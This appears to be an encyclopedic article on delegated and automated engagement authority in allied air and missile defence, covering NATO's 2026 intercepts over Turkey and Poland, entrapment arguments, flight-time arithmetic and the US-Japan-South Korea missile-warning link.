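# Pre-delegated and automated engagement in allied air and missile defence

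## The decision to intercept and the fear that it commits allies

Integrated air and missile defence links the sensors, command centres and weapons of several armed services or states so that together they can detect and stop aircraft, drones and missiles. NATO has run a common air defence system since 1961 and later extended it to missiles. The United States and Canada defend their airspace jointly, and the United States, Japan and South Korea exchange missile warnings. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular airborne target, and engagement authority is the right to order or permit one.

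A ballistic missile can arrive within minutes of its launch, so allies decide much of their response beforehand. They write rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against what their forces may use force. They also practise pre-delegation, giving a subordinate authority before an attack to engage under stated conditions. Some of their weapons allow automated engagement, in which a machine selects the target and fires under set rules unless a person intervenes. These measures speed up the response, but a government may have to live with the consequences of a shot it had no say in. The most serious of these is entrapment, in which an ally draws a state into a conflict that the state would otherwise have stayed out of.

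### One missile, from detection to assessment

On 4 March 2026, the fifth day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean destroyed a ballistic missile that had crossed Iraq and Syria on its way to southern Turkey. Turkey and NATO say that Iran fired it, but Iran's general staff denied having fired at Turkey. The fullest official account is *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026), a statement from SHAPE, the headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands NATO operations. According to the statement, NATO launched an interceptor less than ten minutes after identifying the threat.

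Detection usually begins with a satellite that detects the heat of the launch, or with a radar near the launching country. Some allies own suitable satellites. Turkey hosts a US-supplied radar at Kürecik, in Malatya province. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that US troops operate the radar and that it can detect Iranian launches. SHAPE did not disclose which sensor first detected the missile of 4 March.

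The next step is tracking. In the simplified timeline of NATO's *Ballistic Missile Intercept* (2016), the rocket stages burn out about a quarter of the way into the flight. From then on the missile mostly coasts, and computers can work out its path from radar measurements. Early estimates provide warning data, which describe the launch, the path and the likely point of impact well enough to alert people. To guide an interceptor, a crew needs fire-control data, which must be much more precise and arrive without delay. An ally may be able to supply warning data but not fire-control data. Among allied contributions to tracking, NATO (2016) listed a Dutch plan to fit four frigates with long-range warning radars, a similar Danish plan and a British ground-based radar.

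Next someone has to establish what the object is and whom it threatens. The command centre for this work is at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and all members pay for its core systems. In NATO's 2016 timeline, the "system" calculates the trajectory, evaluates the threat and chooses the interceptor. In 2026, SHAPE credited "NATO service members" with identifying the threat and confirming its trajectory. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can confirm what a computer has calculated, but they don't show how much judgement the person exercised in those minutes. The centre also sends predicted impact areas to national authorities, who warn their populations.

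Permission to fire is the step that matters most for allies' consent, and the one with the least public information. *NATO Summit Brings BMD Details Into Focus* (2012), on ballistic missile defence (BMD), reports that the heads of state at NATO's Chicago summit in May 2012 agreed that a top commander would give the launch order without needing a plenary session. They named SACEUR as commander of the mission. SHAPE's account of the 2026 intercept does not identify the officer who gave the order or that officer's level of command.

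In NATO's timeline, the interceptor is launched about halfway through the missile's flight and meets it about three-quarters of the way through. *US destroyer shoots down Iranian missile heading for Türkiye* (Kutielieva and Petrenko, 2026) relayed a CNN report that an American destroyer in the Mediterranean had fired, but NATO did not confirm the platform. Among other allies, Spain hosts four US warships with the Aegis radar and missile system, and Romania and Poland each host a land-based version of it. Several members also offer their own ground-based air and missile defence batteries, either Patriot or SAMP/T.

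Assessment covers whether the interceptor hit, and then the wider consequences of the engagement. Debris fell near the town of Dörtyol in Hatay province, and local reports attributed it to the interceptor, according to Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week's Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*. The commander of NATO's Air Command raised the alert level of missile defences across the alliance the same day, and SACEUR agreed. The member states' ambassadors did not meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, until 5 March, the day after the intercept. NATO (2026) reported that they condemned the attack and expressed solidarity with Turkey, and according to SHAPE they unanimously backed the higher alert. Daily Sabah's *NATO reaffirms readiness after Iran strike toward Türkiye* recorded more intercepts on 9 and 13 March and again later in the month.

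### Sharing, delegating and automating

In allied air defence, sharing information, delegating authority to a person and letting a machine fire can exist separately, but accounts often conflate them.

In its policy on integrated air and missile defence, which defence ministers endorsed in February 2025, NATO undertakes to share early warning of missile launches with national authorities so that they can protect people and infrastructure (NATO, 2025). A government that receives such a warning can sound its sirens without using a weapon or giving anyone the right to shoot on its behalf.

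Allies can also delegate engagement authority to a person. At their Ankara summit in July 2026 they agreed to turn the patrols that guard Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian airspace into an air defence mission. According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, engagement authority for the mission rests with SACEUR and passes through an air operations centre at Uedem, in Germany, to the pilot, who decides and presses the button. That authority would hold even for a target that the pilot found without any ally's radar.

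Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and other navies carry as a last defence against missiles, is the usual example of a machine that fires without data or authority from an ally. In its automatic mode it searches for a target, tracks it and fires with no further command. The captain of a ship sailing alone can make the decision in advance by switching it on for self-defence.

The intercept of 4 March combined sharing with some form of delegation. It is unknown whether it also involved automated engagement, though SHAPE credited people with the launch. An objection to one of these practices may not apply to the others. For example, a state may welcome a neighbour's radar data but refuse to let the neighbour's officers decide when it fights.

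### Who decides, and what the treaties require

Every NATO member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The Military Committee, NATO's senior military authority, advises the Council. SACEUR, always an American officer, has authority over the integrated air and missile defence system. RFE/RL (2025) explained that each state polices its own airspace as it sees fit, but that for missions under NATO command the Council sets the rules of engagement unanimously and SACEUR carries them out. Governments can still attach national caveats, which limit how their own forces may be used under allied command. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, complained to Euronews (2025) that differing national regulations make matters "complicated when things get tough", and asked for one set of rules.

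Two clauses of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* govern what members owe each other in a crisis. Under the first, Article 4, members "will consult together" whenever any of them believes that the "territorial integrity, political independence or security" of a member is threatened. The threshold is low, and the article obliges members only to talk. Members had invoked it nine times by 23 September 2025, five of them at Turkey's request, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. The Council has also met over air incidents since then. On 12 August 2026, for instance, it discussed airspace violations in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026).

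Article 5, the collective defence clause, provides that an armed attack in Europe or North America on any member "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each member must then assist the victim "forthwith", alone and together with the others, by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The words "as it deems necessary" are important because they let each member choose its own form of help, which need not be military. During the drafting, European governments wanted a promise that American forces would deploy automatically, but the United States declined to give one. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the duty to assist arises only if an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective action. Article 11 also leaves room for constitutional requirements, such as a vote in parliament.

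Neither clause mentions interception. Shooting down a missile does not by itself trigger Article 5, though the missile might count as an armed attack. Article 6 extends the guarantee to members' forces, vessels and aircraft in the Mediterranean, so a retaliatory strike on a member's destroyer there could fall under Article 5 even if it hit no member's territory.

The United States has separate defence treaties with South Korea, signed in 1953, and with Japan, signed in 1960. Each commits its two parties to act against an armed attack within a defined area, in accordance with their constitutional processes. Japan and South Korea have no defence treaty with each other, so Japan would have no treaty duty to fight if North Korea aimed a missile at Seoul. No body comparable to the North Atlantic Council can commit all three governments. If fast interception draws them all into a conflict, it must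 do so by some means other than a common defence clause.

### The argument for entrapment

The fear that interception commits allies is clearest as an argument in four premises:

1. Some attacks require an answer before allies can consult.
2. Governments therefore pass authority in advance to commanders or machines.
3. Adversaries, or the allies themselves, treat one member's shot as the act of all.
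4. This draws the other members into fighting that they would have declined.

The argument fails if any of its steps is false. If outsiders blame only the state that fired, or if the other members can still stay out afterwards, delegation may make those members uncomfortable without trapping them.

There is good evidence that consultation is too slow for an incoming missile. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council met within a day, which was quick for diplomacy, but did not determine that Article 5 applied until 2 October. Concern about speed is also old. When the Council adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted it on the understanding that in a sudden emergency action mattered more than discussion. The Chicago decision of 2012 gave commanders authority in advance, but it does not show whether authority also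 passes to machines.

It is harder to judge whether an adversary would attribute a shot to the whole alliance. In March 2026 Turkey and NATO both described the shot as NATO's, although the ship that fired it was reportedly American. The Secretary General, Mark Rutte, praised SACEUR and "all the Allied personnel involved". The alliance claimed the act for all its members, and an adversary could hold them all responsible for it. Iran, which denied the launch and called Turkey "friendly", gave no public sign of doing so.

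The last premise has the least support in that episode. Gray's *No talk of triggering NATO's Article 5 over Turkey missile shoot-down* reported fears that the alliance could become embroiled in the war, but Rutte said "Nobody's talking about Article 5", as quoted in Gray's *NATO's Rutte does not see need to invoke Art. 5* (2026). Ankara maintained that it had not let the United States use Turkish bases to attack Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian missile headed for Turkey shot down by Nato* (2026). European allies also turned down President Trump's requests that month for help protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO*, so sharing in an interception evidently did not commit them to joining the wider war.

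A later incident in the Gulf fits the fear somewhat better. On 5 June 2026 CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that Iran had fired seven ballistic missiles toward Kuwait and Bahrain hours after US forces shot down four Iranian attack drones. By CENTCOM's account, neither Gulf state had fired at the drones. But US forces also struck Iranian coastal radar sites after shooting down the drones, so the sequence does not show that the interception provoked the missile attack.

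### The opposing view

Defenders of these arrangements argue that allies still have a say because consultation takes place earlier, when governments write the rules. NATO (2012) stated at the time of the Chicago summit that members had agreed the rules under which missile defence would operate, and since NATO works by consensus, any of them could have refused. A commander who fires within those rules carries out a decision the allies have already made. It would also be odd to blame a war on an interceptor, since it destroys something already on its way to an ally.

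They add that a successful intercept gives governments time. NATO's *Ballistic missile defence* states that defences give civilian and military leaders longer to decide on a response in a crisis. The Council met the day after the missile of 4 March to discuss a failed attack. If the missile had killed people in Hatay, the Council would have met under pressure to retaliate. On this view, a missile that gets through carries a greater risk of entrapment than an intercept does.

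Both sides accept that nobody can convene 32 governments while a missile is in the air. They disagree about whether consenting to a rule means consenting to each shot fired under it. The 28 states that were members in 2012 could not have had in mind an intercept during an American and Israeli war with Iran, and four more have joined since, although ministers endorsed a new defence policy in 2025. Allied rules also cannot determine how an adversary will respond to a shot. The claim that an intercept gives governments time holds only if the interceptor hits and the object was a real threat.

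## How much time an attack leaves for consultation

The entrapment argument rests on the premise that some attacks require a response before allies can consult. Elementary mechanics and the dates of past Council meetings are enough to test this, and the result depends on the weapon. A short-range ballistic missile may arrive in less than four minutes, whereas a slow drone can take half an hour to reach an allied border after it first appears on radar.

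### The flight of a ballistic missile

Because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, the mechanics of a thrown stone give a fair estimate of how long it takes to arrive. Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, gives approximations for the most efficient path, the one that covers the greatest distance for a given speed. At short range the missile climbs at 45 degrees, and its speed v and range R obey v² ≈ gR, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The upward part of the speed is v/√2. Gravity needs (v/√2)/g seconds to stop the climb and as long again to bring the missile down. Substituting √(gR) for v gives the flight time:

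t ≈ √(2R/g)

Flight time grows with the square root of range, so a missile fired from four times as far away gives only twice the warning. A missile takes 3.4 minutes to travel 200 km and 8.6 minutes to travel 1,300 km. By Fetter's figures, Ankara is about 900 km from the nearest point in Iran, a flight of roughly seven minutes.

The formula treats the missile as moving at full speed from the first instant, but a Scud-B, a Soviet missile with a range of 300 km, burns its engine for 70 seconds first, which adds about a minute to the flight. The formula also assumes a flat Earth, which Fetter accepts only for ranges below about 500 km. On a round Earth, the coasting phase lasts some 20 seconds longer at a range of 1,000 km and half a minute longer at 1,300 km.

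Both omissions make the formula's estimate too short. The third, the shape of the path, can make it too short or too long, because an attacker whose missile is faster than the range requires can fire it lower or higher than the efficient angle. Nguyen, Amyot-Bourgeois and Astles (2022), in *An Anomaly in Intercept Time for Short Range Ballistic Re-entry Vehicles*, modelled a missile flying at five times the speed of sound from 50 to 200 km away. The interceptor met it less than 125 seconds after launch on depressed (low) paths and more than 250 seconds after launch on lofted (high) ones.

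### What remains for a decision

Detection, track confirmation and the interceptor's flight take up much of an incoming weapon's flight time, which leaves less for a decision. If detection takes 60 seconds and confirmation another 30 (both illustrative figures), and the interceptor flies for 150 seconds, as in one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, these steps take four minutes in total.

| Range | Flight time by the formula | Left for a decision (illustrative) |
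|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 3.4 minutes | none |
| 500 km | 5.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 7.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 1,300 km | 8.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

Different assumptions change these margins but not their scale. Counting the engine burn would add about a minute to each row. A battery that hits missiles close to their target needs a shorter interceptor flight. If 60 seconds were enough, the defender at 200 km would have just under a minute. In 2016, NATO put the window for missile defence at "a matter of minutes, sometimes of seconds". The interceptor of March 2026 was launched less than ten minutes after NATO identified the threat, which fits the upper end of this range.

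Waiting to launch can sometimes lead to an earlier intercept. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, an interceptor slower than the missile did best against a lofted shot from 200 km if it launched about 110 seconds after the missile. Launching at 50 seconds delayed the intercept by about a minute. The interceptor in the model also coasts, so one fired early loses speed climbing toward a target that is still too high for it to reach. Detection and tracking would take up most of those 110 seconds, however, and on the illustrative figures above the commander would have about 20 seconds to deliberate without delaying the intercept. Against a missile on a depressed path, any delay in launching postpones the intercept.

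Large salvos leave less time for a decision because the defender wants time for a second shot. If ten missiles are incoming and each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, firing once at each missile gives a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, chance of stopping all ten. Firing again at any missile that survives the first shot raises that chance to 0.96¹⁰, or 66 per cent. But a crew that waits to see whether the first interceptor has missed needs time for a second one to fly. If that flight takes 150 seconds, the decision time would fall from 4.6 minutes to about two at 1,300 km, and to one minute at 1,000 km. At 500 km there would be no time for a second shot.

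Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, leave less time for consultation because they are detected later. A ballistic missile on an efficient path peaks at about a quarter of its range, so one fired from 1,000 km away rises to 250 km and comes into a distant radar's view early. *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat* (Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, 2025), written by two officers at a NATO-accredited air power centre, says a hypersonic glider typically starts its glide at 20 to 60 km. At that height the curve of the Earth hides it for longer. Its point of impact also stays uncertain because it can turn, which matters for consultation because the defenders may not know until late which ally it threatens. According to the paper, the air defence crew has "mere seconds to verify, identify, prioritize, decide, and engage". In that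 time it must also judge whether the place under attack is worth defending, whether the warhead might be nuclear and how many interceptors to use.

### Cruise missiles, jets and drones

A cruise missile flies under power at low altitude, and most types are no faster than an airliner. At an illustrative 900 km/h, it covers 15 km a minute, so detecting it 300 km away leaves 20 minutes. But a radar antenna 20 metres above flat ground has a line of sight of just under 50 km to a missile flying at 50 metres, which leaves about three minutes. An airborne radar sees much farther, and NATO sent a surveillance plane when three cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Polish prosecutors identified the missiles as Russian-made Kh-101s, but the Kremlin denies responsibility.

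*Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland* (Meier, 2026) reports that a Swedish fighter on patrol that day had NATO's clearance to fire under certain conditions, but the pilot did not fire because he could not identify the target in poor visibility. The objects spent only a few minutes in Polish airspace, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *В Польше объяснили, почему военные не сбивали российские воздушные цели* (2026). Even after they had fallen, Poland's defence minister first described them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone, according to NV's *Russian Kh-101 missile and jet drone land in eastern Poland* (2026). Because authority to fire had been delegated, the pilot did not have to wait for permission, but he still needed time to identify the target.

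A crewed jet can fly faster than most cruise missiles, but it usually leaves more time to decide because its pilot can respond to a warning. Three armed Russian MiG-31s entered Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025 and stayed for more than ten minutes. NATO reported that allied fighters intercepted them and escorted them out. A commander facing a jet can begin with measures short of firing, such as a warning or an escort, but loses that option if the jet attacks.

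Drones are the slowest of these threats. At 180 km/h, a propeller-driven drone covers 3 km a minute, so one 90 km away takes half an hour to arrive. That is longer than the whole flight of any ballistic missile in the table, and it leaves time for at least some consultation by telephone.

### How long allies take to consult

NATO uses the word "consultation" for exchanging information, for telling allies about a decision a government has taken or is about to take, and for seeking consensus on what to do. A commander can notify allies in seconds over an open line, but asking one minister for permission takes longer. If reaching a minister, explaining the situation and getting an answer took three minutes (again an illustrative figure), the call would just fit within the flight time of a missile fired from 1,000 or 1,300 km away, but not one fired from 500 km.

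Agreement among 32 governments is much harder to get quickly, even if all of them are telephoned at once, because the decision must wait for the slowest to answer. If each government had a 95 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the others, all 32 would do so in about one case in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), and any of them might still say no.

After recent incidents, allies met anywhere from the same day to 13 days later. The quickest meeting was on 10 September 2025, the day several Russian drones entered Poland. PBS's *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025) reports that the talks were part of a regular ambassadors' meeting and that Polish and Dutch fighters had already shot down some of the drones. The Council met one day after the missile intercept of March 2026 and four days after the MiG-31 flight over Estonia. Anadolu Ajansı's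 *NATO, Polonya hava sahasının ihlalini görüşmek için toplanacak* reported that NATO had scheduled a meeting for three days after the missiles of 20 November 2026. The longest gap was the 13 days between 30 July 2026, when a Kh-101 came down in Poland, and 12 August, when the Council discussed airspace violations. Großwald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence* (2026) notes that no ally had asked for Article 4 talks in between.

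These intervals don't show how fast the Council could move. It met after each event, when there was no longer a decision to make about firing, and governments had political reasons to hurry or to wait. Коммерсантъ's *Rapporteur* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on anonymous sources, describes the Secretary General's office as urging members not to request Article 4 talks too often, in case the mechanism loses its meaning. Every member keeps a permanent delegation in Brussels, so a Council expecting an attack could presumably assemble within an hour or two, but that is still many times the flight time of a short-range missile.

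So the premise holds for ballistic missiles at all the ranges considered here, for hypersonic weapons and for cruise missiles that radar detects late. In these cases, no procedure could fit a Council decision between detection and impact. For ballistic missiles fired from 500 km or less, there is probably not even time to telephone one minister. A government that wants a defence against such weapons has to set the conditions for firing in advance.

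With jets and drones, there is time to call one minister, so governments that delegate the decision do so by choice. They may have good reasons, since several drones may arrive at once, and a pilot waiting for an answer can lose a brief chance to fire where the debris would fall on open ground. On 15 September 2026 Italian jets under NATO command shot down a drone that had entered Lithuanian airspace. Mark Rutte called this "collective defence in action" in NATO's *Secretary General and Lithuanian Prime Minister discuss eastern flank defence* (2026). Großwald is more critical, arguing that delegating the decision to fire while nobody requests consultation keeps the response "below the level at which Allies would have to decide anything together". This criticism has force for slow targets, because shortage of time does not by itself explain why ministers are absent from the decision.

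### The drone that has not yet crossed

The decision is hard when a drone, or a cruise missile detected early, is still over a neighbouring country. A drone flying at 180 km/h that appears on radar 90 km short of the Polish border gives Poland 30 minutes to act before it crosses. If Poland waits until then and the drone is heading for a town 15 km inside the border, only five minutes remain, and the wreckage will probably fall on Polish soil. Firing early is therefore better from a purely military point of view.

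But firing early means firing over Ukraine, at an object that may never leave it. *Poland discloses why it didn't shoot down Russian cruise missile* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Poland tracked 11 objects on 20 November, three of which crossed the border. If Polish crews had fired at all 11 before the border, they would have fired at eight that were not going to enter Poland. Ukraine has asked its European backers for this kind of help, but Russia could reasonably regard it as Poland joining the war.

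Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, has argued that an approaching missile or drone "already poses a direct threat", so shooting it down over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would be self-defence. This argument is most persuasive when the object is clearly heading for Poland, and less so when it might still turn towards a Ukrainian city. Sikorski was also wary of the damage such shots could cause. ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026) reports that by 2 December he was calling the idea a Ukrainian proposal whose practicality allies should analyse. Several ministers supported Poland's request that day. Rutte had already said, 11 days after the missiles fell, that there was "no consensus" on shooting over Ukrainian territory.

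Granting authority in advance cannot avoid that disagreement, because the Council would first have to agree on the rules for using it. Poland could still accept Ukraine's request on its own. The other 31 members would then face the consequences of a shot they had time to discuss but did not approve.

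## Shared missile warning between the United States, Japan and South Korea

By the flight-time formula, a missile fired from near Pyongyang would reach Seoul, about 200 km away, in about three and a half minutes, and Tokyo, about 1,300 km away, in less than nine. Neither flight leaves time to ask an ally for its radar readings, so since December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea have shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time. The link gives nobody authority to fire, so it can be used to judge whether sharing information can draw a state into an ally's conflict even when no government has delegated any authority.

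### From exchange on request to real time

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and mistrust between the two countries long kept their armed forces from sharing secrets directly. A planned agreement to share military information collapsed in 2012 (Klingner, 2014, *U.S. Needs Asian Allies to Share North Korea Threat Information*).

Two years later the US, Japanese and South Korean defence ministries got around the problem by sharing information through Washington. Under their *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014), Seoul or Tokyo gives classified information to the Pentagon, which marks it with an equivalent US classification and passes it to the other. The receiving ministry protects it under its earlier secrecy agreement with the United States. The arrangement covers only nuclear and missile threats from North Korea. It is not legally binding, and a participant can leave by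 notifying the other two. AFP's *US allies agree trilateral accord on N Korea intelligence* (2014) described the use of Washington as an intermediary as a sign of long-held distrust.

South Korea and Japan signed a direct agreement, the General Security of Military Information Agreement, in November 2016. It covers only military secrets of Level II or lower, according to Yang's *The Key to Korea-US-Japan Intelligence Exchange is 'Real-Time'*. Jang's *Sharing North Korean Missile Information Benefits South Korea, US, and Japan* explains that the two countries exchange information under the agreement on request. It was therefore no more useful than the 2014 arrangement while a missile was in the air. South Korea and Japan each received real-time warnings from the United States, but not from each other.

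In October 2022 a North Korean missile flew over Japan. Six weeks later, the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea declared that they intended to share missile warning data in real time (White House, *Phnom Penh Statement on Trilateral Partnership for the Indo-Pacific*, 2022). At Camp David in August 2023 they set a deadline of the end of that year and announced that their forces had just practised the exchange at sea (White House, *The Spirit of Camp David*, 2023). US Indo-Pacific Command led the work on the shared platform, according to Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023). By November the platform was in the final stages of testing, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The three governments activated it on 19 December 2023, the day after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. The joint statement published by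 Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023) says the platform is meant to protect their peoples by detecting and assessing North Korean missiles together.

### The path of a warning

Choi's *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time* quotes South Korea's defence minister as saying at the time that the three governments now share the launch site, flight path and point of impact around the clock. A computer calculates the launch site and point of impact by extending the measured path backwards and forwards to the ground. Because range grows with the square of speed, a 1 per cent error in the measured speed shifts the predicted impact by 2 per cent of the range, or 26 km for a missile flying 1,300 km. The forecast is still accurate enough to decide which region should sound its sirens.

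South Korean press reports describe the route the data take. Yang traces it in four stages:

1. South Korean destroyers and Green Pine radars report a launch to a South Korean operations centre, the KTMO-Cell. American early-warning satellites, destroyers and reconnaissance aircraft report to a US counterpart, the TMO-Cell.
2. The two centres exchange what they have in real time, as they did before 2023.
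3. The US centre passes the data to Indo-Pacific Command.
4. From there the data go to US Forces Japan and on to Japan's Self-Defense Forces. Japanese data travel the other way.

South Korea and Japan previously shared missile warning data with the United States through separate channels. Yang, in *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information*, reports that the allies connected these channels by linking an Indo-Pacific Command control centre in Hawaii with the command systems of US forces in both countries. If that account is right, South Korea and Japan still have no direct link for sharing warnings. Their exchange is faster than in 2014 but depends on an American relay, which Washington could slow, filter or cut.

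Much else about the link is secret. The joint statement of December 2023 doesn't specify how long data take to reach another country after a detection, how precise they are, or which sensors supply them. In May 2023 a South Korean official said the types of information and the method of sharing were still undecided, and public announcements since then have added little. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the link comes to "real time".

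### What each location adds

Linking radars in Japan and South Korea is useful because the Earth's curvature hides low parts of a missile's flight from distant radars. A radar cannot detect anything lower than roughly d²/2r, where d is the distance from the radar and r is the Earth's radius. For a Japanese ship or coastal radar 1,000 km from the launch site, that height is 78 km, or nearer 60 km if the atmosphere bends the beam strongly. A missile with a range of 300 km peaks at about 75 km on the most efficient path, so the radar would detect it only briefly near the top of its flight or miss it altogether. South Korean radars are much closer and can track the missile almost from launch.

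Japan has the advantage in tracking long flights over the Pacific. The missile of 4 October 2022 flew out of range of South Korea's destroyers and its ballistic missile radar. According to Jang, Seoul put the distance at 4,500 km and the peak height at 970 km, while Tokyo put them at 4,600 km and 1,000 km. The estimates differ by only 2 or 3 per cent, but an error of 100 km is large when predicting where a missile will land. Yang reports that a South Korean military official summed up the exchange by saying that his side was strong on the ascent and Japan on the descent.

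Some South Koreans objected that their country would give more information than it received. The objection has some merit, because a short-range missile aimed at Seoul lands within minutes and Japanese radars may never detect it. South Korea mostly gains better data on missiles that fly past it, while Japan gains early data on missiles that may be heading towards it. South Korea's defence ministry replied that the value of each side's information would vary with the launch point and direction.

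### Warning, track and fire-control data

Forces that receive a missile warning still need a shared track before they can shoot on it. A shared track is a continuously updated record of one object's position and speed, numbered so that all users know they are referring to the same object.

| Level of sharing | What the receiver can do with it | Place in the three-way link |
|---|---|---|
| Warning data | Alert people and point its own radar at the right part of the sky | Shared since December 2023 |
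| Shared track | Follow the missile beyond its own horizon and prepare to fire | Outside the link, according to Seoul |
| Fire-control data | Launch and guide an interceptor | Outside the link, according to Seoul |

It is unclear where shared warning information ends and tracking information begins. Yang reports that South Korea's defence ministry ruled out sharing "missile information", by which it meant detection, tracking and engagement information. Yet its minister later included flight trajectory, which is derived from tracking, in the information the three states would share. The difference presumably lies in how precise the data are and how often the sender updates them, details the governments keep secret.

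The upper boundary is firmer because it is set by physics. A missile on a 1,000 km flight coasts at about 3.1 km per second, so a message five seconds old gives a position more than 15 km behind it. A computer can estimate the missile's current position, but any error in the measured speed makes the estimate worse over time. If the speed is off by 10 metres per second, the estimate will be off by 1 km after 100 seconds. That makes no practical difference to sounding a siren, but it could matter to an interceptor, which has only a small sensor for the last part of its flight and can correct only a limited miss.

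A Japanese ship could rely on an ally's data for part or all of an interception. In what the US Navy calls "launch on remote", a ship fires using another sensor's track, then guides the interceptor with its own radar once the target rises into view. In "engage on remote", it relies on outside data throughout. For either, South Korean radars would have to send measurements much faster than a warning requires, with a common clock and coordinate system and an estimate of the error in each measurement, and the ship's weapon system would have to accept them. The Japanese and South Korean navies both operate the American Aegis system, so the engineering is feasible, although relaying data through several headquarters adds delay.

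The political changes would be harder, and a better data link would not bring them about. Seoul would have to drop its public limit on what it shares, and all three governments would have to trust one another's measurements enough to fire interceptors based on them. They would also need rules for when South Korean and Japanese tracks disagree. Each government would need legal authority to fire in defence of another state, and Japanese and South Korean law differ on this.

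### South Korea and the American missile defence network

Successive South Korean governments have denied that they are joining a US-led missile defence network, known in the Korean debate as MD. China is a large part of the reason. When the United States deployed a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea in 2017, China protested that the battery's radar could see into Chinese territory, and Chinese retaliation hurt South Korean businesses. Later that year, South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the country would not join the American network and that security cooperation with the United States and Japan would not become a military alliance.

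The planned link revived the dispute over MD. In November 2022 Moon Hong-sik, a defence ministry spokesman, called fears of integration an "overinterpretation". He argued that the term MD would apply only if states worked at the same level from the development of missiles to their deployment, according to Jang's report of the briefing. The ministry also stressed that it would build on the 2014 arrangement. Yang describes this emphasis as an attempt to keep the new link out of the MD controversy.

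Washington's descriptions of the link make that separation harder to maintain. The White House's *The Trilateral Leaders' Summit at Camp David* (2023) lists the exchange of warning data under the heading "Improved Cooperation on Ballistic Missile Defense", and the leaders committed at the summit to pursuing "enhanced" ballistic missile defence cooperation. The three governments were already discussing information sharing and wider missile defence cooperation together in 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Japan, South Korea Advance Missile Defense Discussions*. Since June 2024 they have also held an exercise called Freedom Edge, which includes practice in joint missile defence.

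Moon's test is too demanding to be of much use, since a state could guide an ally's interceptors without having helped to develop them. A more useful test is whether South Korean data can direct American or Japanese interceptors. By that test, Seoul's denial holds as long as the link carries only warnings. But outsiders cannot check that limit, and officials could relax it without signing a new treaty.

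### Objections from Pyongyang and Beijing

Choi reports that North Korean state media called the scheme "a dangerous military action" a few days before activation and said it would worsen the confrontation. One reply is that a warning link does nothing until North Korea launches a missile. Pyongyang could answer that warning helps the side that strikes first to blunt the retaliation. This is a familiar argument against missile defence in general, but it applies weakly here because both allies already received American warnings and the link adds no interceptors.

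China is concerned that the sensors might be used to observe areas beyond North Korea. The allies can reply that the United States already received South Korean radar data in real time before 2023. The link added an exchange between South Korea and Japan, so it gave the United States little new ability to observe China from South Korea. The allies can also point to their documents, which confine the link to North Korean missiles, but this is a weaker reply because that limit is a matter of policy and the same cables could presumably carry data on a Chinese launch.

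The link also faces the political objection that it hardens a bloc. North Korea has said the Freedom Edge drill shows that the United States intends to lay siege to China and pressure Russia, according to ABC News' *US, South Korea and Japan to hold trilateral drill* (2026), while South Korea's military calls the exercise defensive. Asia Economy's *US Followed by Japan Sharing North Korea Missile Info in Real Time* noted fears among some South Koreans in 2022 that closer three-way cooperation would speed a new Cold War. Technical limits on the data cannot answer this objection, because it concerns what the cooperation signifies.

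### The record since activation

North Korean missile launches have put the link to frequent use. North Korea fired two short-range missiles on 20 September 2026, its 14th ballistic launch of the year, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan hold consultations over N. Korea's latest missile launches* (2026), and about ten more on 29 October. Senior diplomats of the three countries conferred by telephone the day after each launch (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan discuss N. Korea's latest missile launches by phone* (2026) covers the later call), whereas the warning is supposed to arrive during the flight. Because these missiles flew towards the sea, they tested the link as an alarm, but outsiders could not learn from them how useful it would be for an interception.

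The public can verify little about how the allies track missiles, as a dispute over North Korean weapons tests on 25 June 2026 shows. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff did not announce the tests that day. After North Korean media reported them, a South Korean outlet suggested that American curbs on intelligence had kept Seoul from tracking them. The defence ministry replied that South Korea and the United States had tracked the projectiles in real time between 7:27 and 8:20 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026). The Joint Chiefs disclose launches that test ballistic missiles in breach of UN resolutions, but the ministry classed these weapons as "tactical weapons systems". That classification is debatable because North Korea said it had tested warheads for tactical ballistic missiles as well as rockets and artillery shells.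 The ministry's reply did not say whether Japan had received a warning.

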